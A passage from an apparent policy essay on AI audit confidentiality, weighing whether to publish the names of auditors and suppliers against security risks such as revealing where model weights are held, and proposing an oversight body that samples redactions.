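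This argument is stronger for training data than for data centres, because publishing the address of a building that holds model weights helps thieves. It is strongest where the name would lead to a public record of misconduct, as it did for some of the pharmacies that supplied execution drugs. An auditor with the real name can search the same records, but the public has to trust that the auditor did so.

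Confidentiality can also protect a bad auditor. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessments of AI developers are usually done under private contracts with strict secrecy terms, and that sometimes even the assessor's identity is secret. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied audits of online platforms under EU and UK law and warned that traditional audit firms could turn ambitious methods into routine, or dilute them through layers of subcontracts and tight deadlines. Each subcontractor that learns a host's name also makes a leak more likely and harder to trace.

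Brundage and colleagues would keep much of an audit's content private but publish who did it, when, why and how. They would also set up an oversight body that could inspect auditors' work. At their two highest levels of assurance, they expect stricter independence and several auditors. An oversight body could check a sample of redactions each year and publish the share it found unjustified, which would test the secrecy claims without releasing any names.

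Such checks increase the number of people who know a supplier's name. In the example above, the small host would let at most six people know its name, so a clean team of four would leave room for two inspectors.
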